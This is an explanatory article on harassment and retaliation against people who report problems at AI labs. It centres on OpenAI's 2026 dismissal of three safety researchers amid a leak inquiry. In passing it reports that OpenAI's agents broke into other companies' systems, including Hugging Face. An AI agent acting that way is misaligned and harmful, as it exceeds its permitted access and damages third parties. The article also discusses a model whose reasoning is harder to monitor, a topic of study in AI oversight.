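# Harassment and discrediting campaigns against people who report incidents at AI labs

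## What retaliation looks like when nobody is fired

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to a manager, a regulator or the public. Retaliation is harm done to that person because of the report. Dismissal leaves a record, with a date, a letter and usually a stated reason. But employers, colleagues and strangers can also punish a whistleblower who keeps the job or who left years ago. They may leak the whistleblower's name, tell the press that the whistleblower is a thief, hire a detective, post a home address, or just stop inviting the whistleblower to meetings.

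In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of other companies, including the software company Hugging Face. The public depends heavily on insiders, and on outside researchers whom companies give access, to learn how such failures happen. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI afterwards dismissed three safety researchers and said publicly that they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers deny.

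A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of what it says, who makes it and who receives it. For example, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, as summarised by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, forbids retaliation against employees who report a breach of any law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. That summary covers an engineer in San Francisco who tells her manager that a product breaks a privacy rule. It does not cover her if she tells a newspaper that a lawful AI model is dangerous, because neither the content nor the recipient qualifies. A US worker who claims retaliation must also show an adverse action, which is a harm serious enough for the law to count and need not be dismissal. The British and Australian term is detriment, meaning harm that a person suffers because of a report.

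### The forms

Isolation at work is the quietest form of retaliation. Managers leave the person who reported out of decisions, colleagues stop talking to them, and the good projects go to someone else. Each event can be explained innocently, and the worker may be unable to say when it began. One insider at a leading AI company, in an interview for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, expected that using the official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

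Exposing a reporter's identity matters because almost every other form of retaliation requires knowing whom to target. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, keeps a database of cases. Its *Anonymous Sources* includes a February 2026 story from the news site The Information. According to a single anonymous source, OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's Slack messages, email and documents, then fed it news articles to find out which employees had access to the leaked material. A company can legitimately look for people who leak real secrets, and the story contains no evidence that OpenAI punished anyone the tool identified. But the same search would also identify an employee who had warned a journalist about a danger.

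The company or one of its executives may publicly accuse the person who reported the incident of lying, stealing documents or acting from spite, whether in the press, to staff or on social media. The accusation can then come up when the person interviews for other jobs. Often they cannot answer it properly because a confidentiality agreement still covers the details that would settle the matter.

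Some companies investigate the person who made the report. An employer can monitor a worker's devices and movements, or pay outside investigators to look into the person's past, finances and family. According to AIWI, which did not ask Tesla for its side, Lukasz Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after he reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but had still not found work when AIWI wrote up his story.

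Online harassment ranges from abusive replies to threats. Coordinated harassment is repeated hostile contact or posting by several people or accounts acting together against one target. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach or threaten them. The person who posts the address may never threaten anyone, so they can easily deny that the post was an act of intimidation.

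Blacklisting covers any step that keeps a person from finding work elsewhere. It is hard to detect, since the victim only notices that employers don't call back. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, records one such claim. William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, said in a federal complaint of November 2025 that his supervisor had "undermined, marginalized and ultimately blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, which included drunkenness at work. Google had not answered a request for comment. The complaint does not concern AI safety, and it remains an allegation.

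Legal threats include warning letters, lawsuits, demands for documents and contractual penalties. In December 2021 Li Yonghe, a vice-president who had resigned from the Chinese company Alibaba over its handling of a sexual-assault complaint, sued the woman who had made the complaint for defamation. He denied having ignored her. A defamation suit can be a fair remedy for someone who was falsely accused. But it also costs the defendant money and causes stress, whoever wins, so it is impossible to tell from the filing alone whether the suit is meant as a remedy or as retaliation.

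Contracts can discourage people from reporting incidents before anyone has done so. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes the exit papers that OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024, which included a non-disparagement clause banning them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the ban, risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at between $1.7 million and $2 million. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Strictly, this was deterrence rather than retaliation, because the clause applied to people who had made no report and might never have made one.

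### Who did it, and how anyone could prove it

Harm to someone who reports an incident can come from the company itself, agents it hires, colleagues acting on their own, or outsiders with no connection to the company. *How to Stay Healthy and Well When an AI Frontier Lab Doesn't Like You*, a first-person guide by a co-founder of the non-profit More Light, gives a similar list. It adds investors and calls the outsiders "true believers", people who want to protect AI development no matter the consequences.

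Retaliation laws mostly bind employers, so someone who reports an incident has to link the harm they suffer to both the company and their report. How hard each link is to prove depends on who caused the harm.

When the company acts in its own name, as with a demotion or a lawsuit, everyone knows who did it, and the dispute is over why. The company will give a reason, such as poor performance or a breach of policy, and the person who reported the incident has to show that it is a pretext. Useful evidence includes the timing of the action and how the company treated people with similar performance or conduct who hadn't reported anything.

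An anonymous threat presents the opposite difficulty, because the hostility is obvious but the sender is unknown. If a hired agent sent it, the evidence is probably in contracts, invoices and messages that only the company and the agent hold. A reporter can get these records through a court order, a police search or a leak, but many never will. Even with that evidence, the company can say that it paid for research and that the agent exceeded instructions.

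Mistreatment by colleagues may or may not be linked to the company. Colleagues may shun or abuse someone who reports an incident because a manager encouraged it, because a manager tolerated it, or because they are angry that the report has put a bonus or product launch at risk. The first two reasons implicate the company, and the evidence for them is what managers knew and when. Harassment by outsiders usually has no traceable link to the company. A stranger who admires the chief executive can send a hundred abusive messages without having spoken to an employee. The target may have a criminal or defamation complaint against the stranger but none against the company.

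The guide describes two episodes that suggest retaliation but do not prove it. In one, a lab leader told the author that other people, out of love for his company, might do unpredictable things that he could not control. The author took this as a mafia-style threat. In the other, several large law firms turned the author away because a senior executive of the lab had apparently consulted each of them first, which created a conflict of interest. The author calls this a common tactic. The author may be right about both, but a nervous executive might also give such a warning sincerely, and a company with many disputes talks to many law firms. The author names neither the lab nor the executive, so the account remains an allegation.

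If a reporter accuses the company of a harassment campaign before establishing a link, and the harasser turns out to be a stranger acting alone, the company can fairly use the mistake to attack the reporter's judgement. But a lack of proof does not clear the company, because it may only mean that nobody with the power to demand documents looked.

### A reply or a campaign

A company is entitled to answer its critics and to protect secrets such as its models' trained parameters, unpatched security holes, and users' private data. A discrediting campaign, by contrast, is a sustained effort to make someone who reported an incident seem unreliable or malicious, and it targets the person more than the report.

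A lab's public statement about a report can be judged by whether it answers the report or attacks the person who made it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked the labs to let staff speak publicly about risks. OpenAI's spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate mattered, and she pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Her reply did little to address the complaint about confidentiality agreements, but it did not attack the signatories.

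Whether a statement is true does not settle whether it is an attack on the person who reported a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the exit papers in May 2024 and said he had not known about the clause on taking back equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the clause and signed off on it. If Vox was right, his denial was false, but it still was not an attack on Kokotajlo. A campaign can also consist entirely of true statements about, for example, an old conviction or a messy divorce.

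Relevance therefore needs a separate question, which is whether the fact bears on the report's accuracy. A reporter's lack of access to the data described in the report is relevant, but drinking, debts and psychiatric history rarely are. Motive, the favourite subject of discrediting campaigns, is weaker evidence than it looks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined thirty well-known whistleblowers from many industries and judged that at least a third had a grudge and at least 87% had a moral motive. All thirty had reported successfully, so sound reports evidently come from people with grudges quite often.

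One warning sign of a discrediting campaign is hidden coordination, in which several accounts or outlets make the same personal claims in the same week, in similar words, with no sign of their common source. Coordination by itself proves little, because every press office coordinates.

Claims about secrets are harder to judge because outsiders usually cannot check them, but the breadth of a company's demands is a useful guide. A company that wants to protect information can ask for its documents back and name the kind of material at issue. OpenAI's old exit papers went much further. They banned all criticism and forbade signatories to mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day at work, so OpenAI's secrets were as protected from him as before. The extra clause would only have kept him from sharing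 his opinions.

An accusation can frighten other staff even when it is relevant and true. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 raised this in their letter, objecting to the "very public manner" of the company's communications.

### Who reports, and what covers them

No US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation by default. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of state laws, judge-made doctrines, companies' internal policies, and federal laws for particular industries, such as one for railway workers who report safety violations. Which of these apply to a person, if any, depends on their relationship to the lab.

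Current staff have the strongest claim to protection under employment law, but they also have the most to lose. Most of those who speak to the press do so anonymously. AIWI lists sixteen anonymous cases about AI safety or lab leadership between March 2025 and February 2026. The cases had from one to more than thirty sources, who usually went to a newspaper or news site. In one, eight people who knew OpenAI's testing process told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Shortening a test may not break any law. The Right to Warn letter, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

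A company can't fire former staff, but it can punish them through their equity, references, exit contracts or a lawsuit. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" withheld their names. Four of the six still worked at OpenAI, but the other two had left and evidently still thought they had something to fear.

Outside evaluators test models or examine incidents by agreement with the lab. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Because their staff do not work for OpenAI, a law protecting OpenAI's employees does not obviously cover them. The simplest way for the lab to retaliate is to end their access. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said he feared OpenAI would do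 this to METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

Journalists depend on press law and on their ability to keep a source's name secret. The More Light co-founder's guide cautions sources that a journalist may go to court to protect a name but cannot stop a company from working it out by elimination.

Employment law is even less relevant to non-profits that criticise the labs. AIWI records that in September and October 2025 OpenAI sent broad subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to more than seven of them. The subpoenas asked for their communications with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and for information about their funding and their part in the debate over a California AI safety bill. One of the groups lost its insurance cover. A party to a lawsuit may seek evidence from third parties, and AIWI did not ask OpenAI for its explanation, so the record does not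 establish that the subpoenas were a punishment. AIWI includes the subpoenas among its whistleblower cases, while a Future of Life Institute assessment covering the same months lists no known retaliation incidents at OpenAI. The two organisations count different things, so any figure for how often retaliation happens will depend on what is counted.

### How common it is

Most figures on retaliation come from surveys in which workers describe their own experience. The most detailed survey of retaliation short of dismissal is the Ethics Resource Center's *2011 National Business Ethics Survey* (2012). The Center, an American non-profit, surveyed 4,683 employees of US businesses by telephone and online in September 2011. Of those who had reported misconduct, 22% said they had faced retaliation, up from 15% in 2009 and 12% in 2007.

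The sample included only people with a current job, and the list of harms does not include dismissal. The 22% is therefore close to a measure of retaliation against people who kept their jobs, though it misses anyone whom retaliation drove out of work. The Center also asked people who had faced retaliation what forms it took. The last column below multiplies each form's share by 22% to give a rough rate among everyone who had reported something.

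| Form of retaliation, US, 2011 | Share of those who met retaliation | Rough share of all who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Managers excluded them from decisions and work | 64% | 14% |
| Colleagues gave them the cold shoulder | 62% | 14% |
| Managers abused them verbally | 62% | 14% |
| They almost lost their job | 56% | 12% |
| They got no promotion or raise | 55% | 12% |
| Colleagues abused them verbally | 51% | 11% |
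| Employer cut their hours or pay | 46% | 10% |
| Employer moved or reassigned them | 44% | 10% |
| Employer demoted them | 32% | 7% |
| Harassment online | 31% | 7% |
| Physical harm to person or property | 31% | 7% |
| Harassment at home | 29% | 6% |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The Center gives a sampling error of 1.4 percentage points, but that applies to all 4,683 respondents. Only 45% of them had seen misconduct, and 65% of those had reported it. The list of forms comes from the roughly 300 people who said they then suffered retaliation, for whom the error is about six points even if they were a perfect random sample. Between 2009 and 2011, the share who said they had suffered physical harm rose from 4% to 31%. American offices did not become that much more violent in two years, so the sample or the method must have changed. The Center did switch from telephone interviews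 alone to a mixture of telephone and online answers, which it says tended to differ. Heavy users of social networks at work also reported far more retaliation, 56% against 18% for everyone else.

The same research programme now belongs to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative. Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) draws on an online panel of 75,495 employees in 42 countries, surveyed between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46% of those who had reported misconduct perceived retaliation, with a range from 30% in Brazil to 74% in India. According to the Initiative, exclusion is the form people perceive most, and most retaliation begins within three weeks of the report. The US rate was 53%, down from 71% in 2020. EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a brief by the auditors of the Eastern Band of Cherokee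 Indians, gives a US rate of 79% for 2020, citing the Initiative's own 2021 report. The Initiative has changed survey vendors and methods over time and may have grouped types of misconduct differently. These surveys are good evidence that retaliation is common, but the measure moved from 22% to somewhere in the seventies and back to 53% within eleven years, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate.

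These surveys don't check respondents' accounts with their employers, so they measure perceived retaliation. That includes some bad luck and ordinary bad management that respondents mistake for retaliation, and it leaves out blacklisted workers who never learn why employers don't call them. Other polls measure only fear of retaliation. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a poll of just over 1,000 Americans for the law firm, found that a third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct.

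AI in Arabia's *The Unheard Alarms of AI Whistleblowers* reports that 57–67% of "AI whistleblowers" in 30 case studies faced retaliation and that 13% received death threats. The numbers match those of Beri and Baker, who write about a future whistleblower office for the AI industry but use cases from 1978 to 2020, none of them from an AI lab. Those cases span fifteen industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. The four people they name as having received death threats had reported on a maker of aircraft engines, a nuclear services company, a Swiss bank, and the United Nations and the Sudanese government.

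The paper is useful as a study of famous whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker drew 30 names at random from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower charity, and looked up 58 facts about each in interviews and press reports. They found harassment in 27–37% of cases and unjust dismissal in 20–30%, so harassment was, if anything, more common. The lower figure in each range counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds cases where nobody knows. They define harassment broadly, as any action meant to cause psychological harm short of a death threat. Of the four people who sought anonymity, two lost it. The sample is small and contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. Fame probably attracts retaliation, and retaliation also makes whistleblowers famous, so the true rate of retaliation among people who report without becoming famous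 could well be lower.

The best source on AI companies themselves is AIWI's database, but it gives no rate. AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* explains that staff found more than 70 cases and had published 22 by March 2026, six with named whistleblowers and sixteen with anonymous ones. They worked from public documents and invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment. AIWI reports that all six named cases led to some change or scrutiny at the company, probably because cases that do are more likely to become known. The anonymous list is also uneven. It includes the slow start of a data-centre project, and AIWI's summary attributes six of the sixteen cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although the entries add up to seven and six.

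Of the six named people, three founded organisations, one still works for the company he reported, and Krupski won in court but could not find a job. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey of AI insiders, and the university's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI says it will use the answers for its own strategy and for research on how insiders raise concerns.

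## OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. They believe the company punished them for pressing safety concerns and for working closely with outsiders. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Retaliation remains an allegation, as no court, regulator or independent investigator has published a finding on the dismissals.

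Much of the argument since then has been about the researchers' reputations: what OpenAI told reporters, what their former colleagues heard, and how anyone can answer an accusation without knowing its details.

### What they were working on

The fullest account of the case is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. It begins with the reasoning models OpenAI has sold since late 2024, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps, which sometimes show a model planning something its developers would want to stop. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read models' reasoning this way. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

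GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, does less of its reasoning in text that people can read than earlier models did. The newsletter Understanding AI explains the likely reason. A conventional language model passes information forward through a stack of layers to write each token (a word or part of a word). Astra also passes some information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more work before it writes a token. A model that uses 100 layers twice might reason almost as well as a model with 200, and it needs less memory. But people can't read the extra reasoning it does between tokens. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within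 a factor of two of GPT-4's.

This design is both a safety concern and a trade secret. Rivals would like to know how the looping works, while researchers who think it dangerous want the whole industry to agree on limits, which is hard without discussing the design. Most of the dispute over the three researchers is about this conflict.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with roughly two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

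Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the scope of METR's outside inquiry caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact for METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

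Within a few months, Greenblatt was both campaigning against a type of model design that OpenAI was pursuing and helping to investigate OpenAI with its permission. An OpenAI employee could have good reasons to talk to him in either role, but a security officer looking for a leak could also reasonably wonder what they talked about.

METR's report, published in late August, showed how large the attack had been. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing new reporting that the company might have limited the outside audit. METR's level of access was therefore already a political question when OpenAI began looking for the leaker.

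Wang, by contrast, was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). She had signed the July open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to the researchers' own letter, she also coined "pacing", the term the campaign adopted.

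### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak, and the company's security investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

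The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages. It is unclear from published accounts whether the researchers could have refused to unlock their phones without consequences.

Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. No one has publicly identified the newspaper's source.

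About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

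The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the same day. OpenAI told the paper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but declined to name them. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report on his blog, thezvi, and adds that OpenAI described the misconduct as going further than that. OpenAI also denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

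### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers answered in a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, which they published on X on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

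Most of the letter was about OpenAI's future conduct. The three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers keep talking to the wider safety field. They also asked for clear rules on contact with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". That request is consistent with their claim that they followed the norms of the time, but also with their having crossed a line that OpenAI had defined poorly.

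On 7 October, the day before publication, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They called the company "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and repeated that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. They also praised the three for their contributions and willingness to challenge ideas. They declined to give more detail because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. The company separately told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

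Later in October the Journal published its longer investigation, which covered the phone checks and the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the paper that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. What they report hearing, and how each side answers, comes to this:

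| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels; disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the sole reason; the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
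| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak; disappearing messages | He never shared intellectual property, and OpenAI had authorised his talks with Greenblatt | The same as for Korbak |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

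The reasons for the three dismissals differ, which critics of OpenAI see as a sign of pretext. That is weak evidence by itself, since three people can break three different rules. OpenAI's answer about Wang is more puzzling. If the access was acceptable, OpenAI must object to something she did with it, or to some other act that she says nobody mentioned to her. OpenAI has not said which.

In his post of 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had criticised his communication with METR without giving details, and had given no other reason for dismissing him. The Journal later reported that, according to him and Balesni, OpenAI's leaders had cited disappearing messages. The two versions may describe the same complaint, since Greenblatt was working for METR, but if so, Korbak had heard at least one detail.

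### The case for OpenAI

The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors, and somebody had apparently leaked part of OpenAI's. A company that discovers such a leak will investigate the people who knew about the design and talked to outsiders. The Free Press Journal notes that a Saudi national had been arrested only weeks before for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, so the company had grounds to worry about espionage as well as gossip.

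Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has a similar restriction. In October it agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees. It encouraged employees to share information with METR but excluded model architectures, because it considered them especially likely to leak. A rule against discussing architecture with outside safety researchers is therefore not unusual, and it is not necessarily aimed at critics.

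Disappearing messages also make investigations harder. They are sensible protection against hackers, as Korbak says, but they erase evidence that could implicate or clear an employee suspected of sharing a secret. An employer might reasonably object to their use in work conversations with a suspected leaker even if it could not prove a leak. Whether using them justifies dismissal depends on what the policy said and how many other employees did the same.

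OpenAI had also tolerated these critics before. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that it allowed him to say so. While working at OpenAI, Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. If the company wanted to silence them for such views, it could have acted earlier. But the stakes had risen by September, when the Hugging Face attack and Astra's design had become a public embarrassment.

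Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that OpenAI could have legal, ethical and practical reasons to withhold its evidence even if it acted properly. Publishing an employee's alleged misconduct may harm that person further and invite a lawsuit. It might also reveal the secret the company says it is protecting.

The evidence on the other side is mostly circumstantial. The three were prominent advocates of outside scrutiny and slower development, OpenAI dismissed them on the same afternoon, and it has not shown anyone its proof. Koch (2026) stresses the timing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. On 29 September, OpenAI signed a White House accord that committed it to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days later it dismissed a point of contact for one such evaluator. All three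 authors have either worked inside a leading lab or help AI whistleblowers, so they write as advocates. The sequence is accurate, but the leak inquiry began before the accord, which weakens the inference that the accord explains the dismissal.

The investigators also questioned other employees. The three researchers' claim of pretext would be much stronger if any of those employees had also used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI dismissed or disciplined everyone who did so, whatever their views on safety. Only OpenAI has the records that would show which happened.

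After the Signal story, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the dismissals were caused by a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Such a mistake would not be retaliation, but it would still be unfair to the three researchers and could frighten their colleagues.

### Was it a discrediting campaign?

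OpenAI's on-the-record statements only partly fit the definition of a discrediting campaign. The company alleged misconduct at work but did not bring up the researchers' private lives, health, finances or competence, and it praised their safety work in the same note that accused them of a breach of trust. It also endorsed their recommendations. People who try to discredit a report don't usually agree with it in public, though endorsing broad principles commits a company to little. The allegation bears on whether the three can be trusted with secrets, but it has almost no bearing on whether Astra is harder to monitor, which OpenAI acknowledges in its own system card.

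The case against OpenAI is stronger on evidence, because the company has published no message, document, policy text or date to support its accusation. By referring to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", it also told the public that the three had done something worse than they admitted. It did not say what, so they cannot rebut the claim and prospective employers cannot judge it. If privacy was the concern, OpenAI could have confirmed only that they had left.

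Some of the dispute would be easy to check. Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive should exist, and Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt and OpenAI's policy on messaging apps may exist in writing. These records need not reveal anything about Astra's architecture, and an independent reviewer could examine them in confidence and report whether they support the company. The researchers invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns to them directly, and Balesni predicted that it would not.

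There is less evidence for the alleged hidden campaign. KJZZ quotes Wang as writing that people at the company were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". According to the letter, several versions of events were circulating among staff, including one in which the three were The Information's source. Rumours would spread after any sudden dismissal of three well-known colleagues, especially during a leak inquiry, and nobody has published a message in which a manager started or encouraged one. The Journal did not specify whether the unnamed people who described the alleged sharing were executives, ordinary colleagues or friends of the researchers.

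The public record supports criticizing OpenAI for making a serious accusation against three people whom it knew the press would identify, keeping the evidence to itself, and expanding the accusation when they replied. It does not support calling this a campaign, because OpenAI's statements came mostly in answer to reporters and to the letter, and nothing published so far shows a coordinated effort to continue the attack.

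Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and the colleagues have not spoken publicly. But an employee who does not know what the three did cannot tell what conduct is safe, so the cautious choice is to avoid outside researchers altogether.

### Inquiries and statements after October

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked eleven groups of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising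 safety concerns or for speaking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

These are the right questions, but a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel an answer. By the start of December 2026, no reply about the dismissals had become public, nor had any lawsuit by the three researchers or any regulator's inquiry into how OpenAI treated them.

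California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, over a different matter. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, accuses the company of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety and accountability. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Neither report mentions the dismissals. The case might still bring relevant documents to light, because lawyers trying to prove a claim about internal culture may ask how the company treated staff who raised concerns.

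The researchers feared that OpenAI would drop METR, but it has not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements in November with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to carry out two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

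The terms are more relevant to their other worry, that staff will stop talking to outsiders. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

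An approved list gives employees the clear rule the three had asked for, but a worker cannot use that channel to tell an assessor about a danger without the company knowing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Critics of the 2026 dismissals often point to OpenAI's history. The closest parallel is the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, a group formed to study how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI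 is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted them among eight safety-minded people who had recently left.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo on what he saw as OpenAI's poor security and had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a summary of the interview, cautions that it gives only his version. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

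Both cases involve an accusation of leaking, contact with outside researchers, and a company denial that safety or security advocacy played any part. They differ in how much the accused knew about why they were fired. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for, so he could describe it in public and let listeners judge. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse, and suggests the experience might have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. That would explain why OpenAI said so little, but it wouldn't show whether the company had good evidence.

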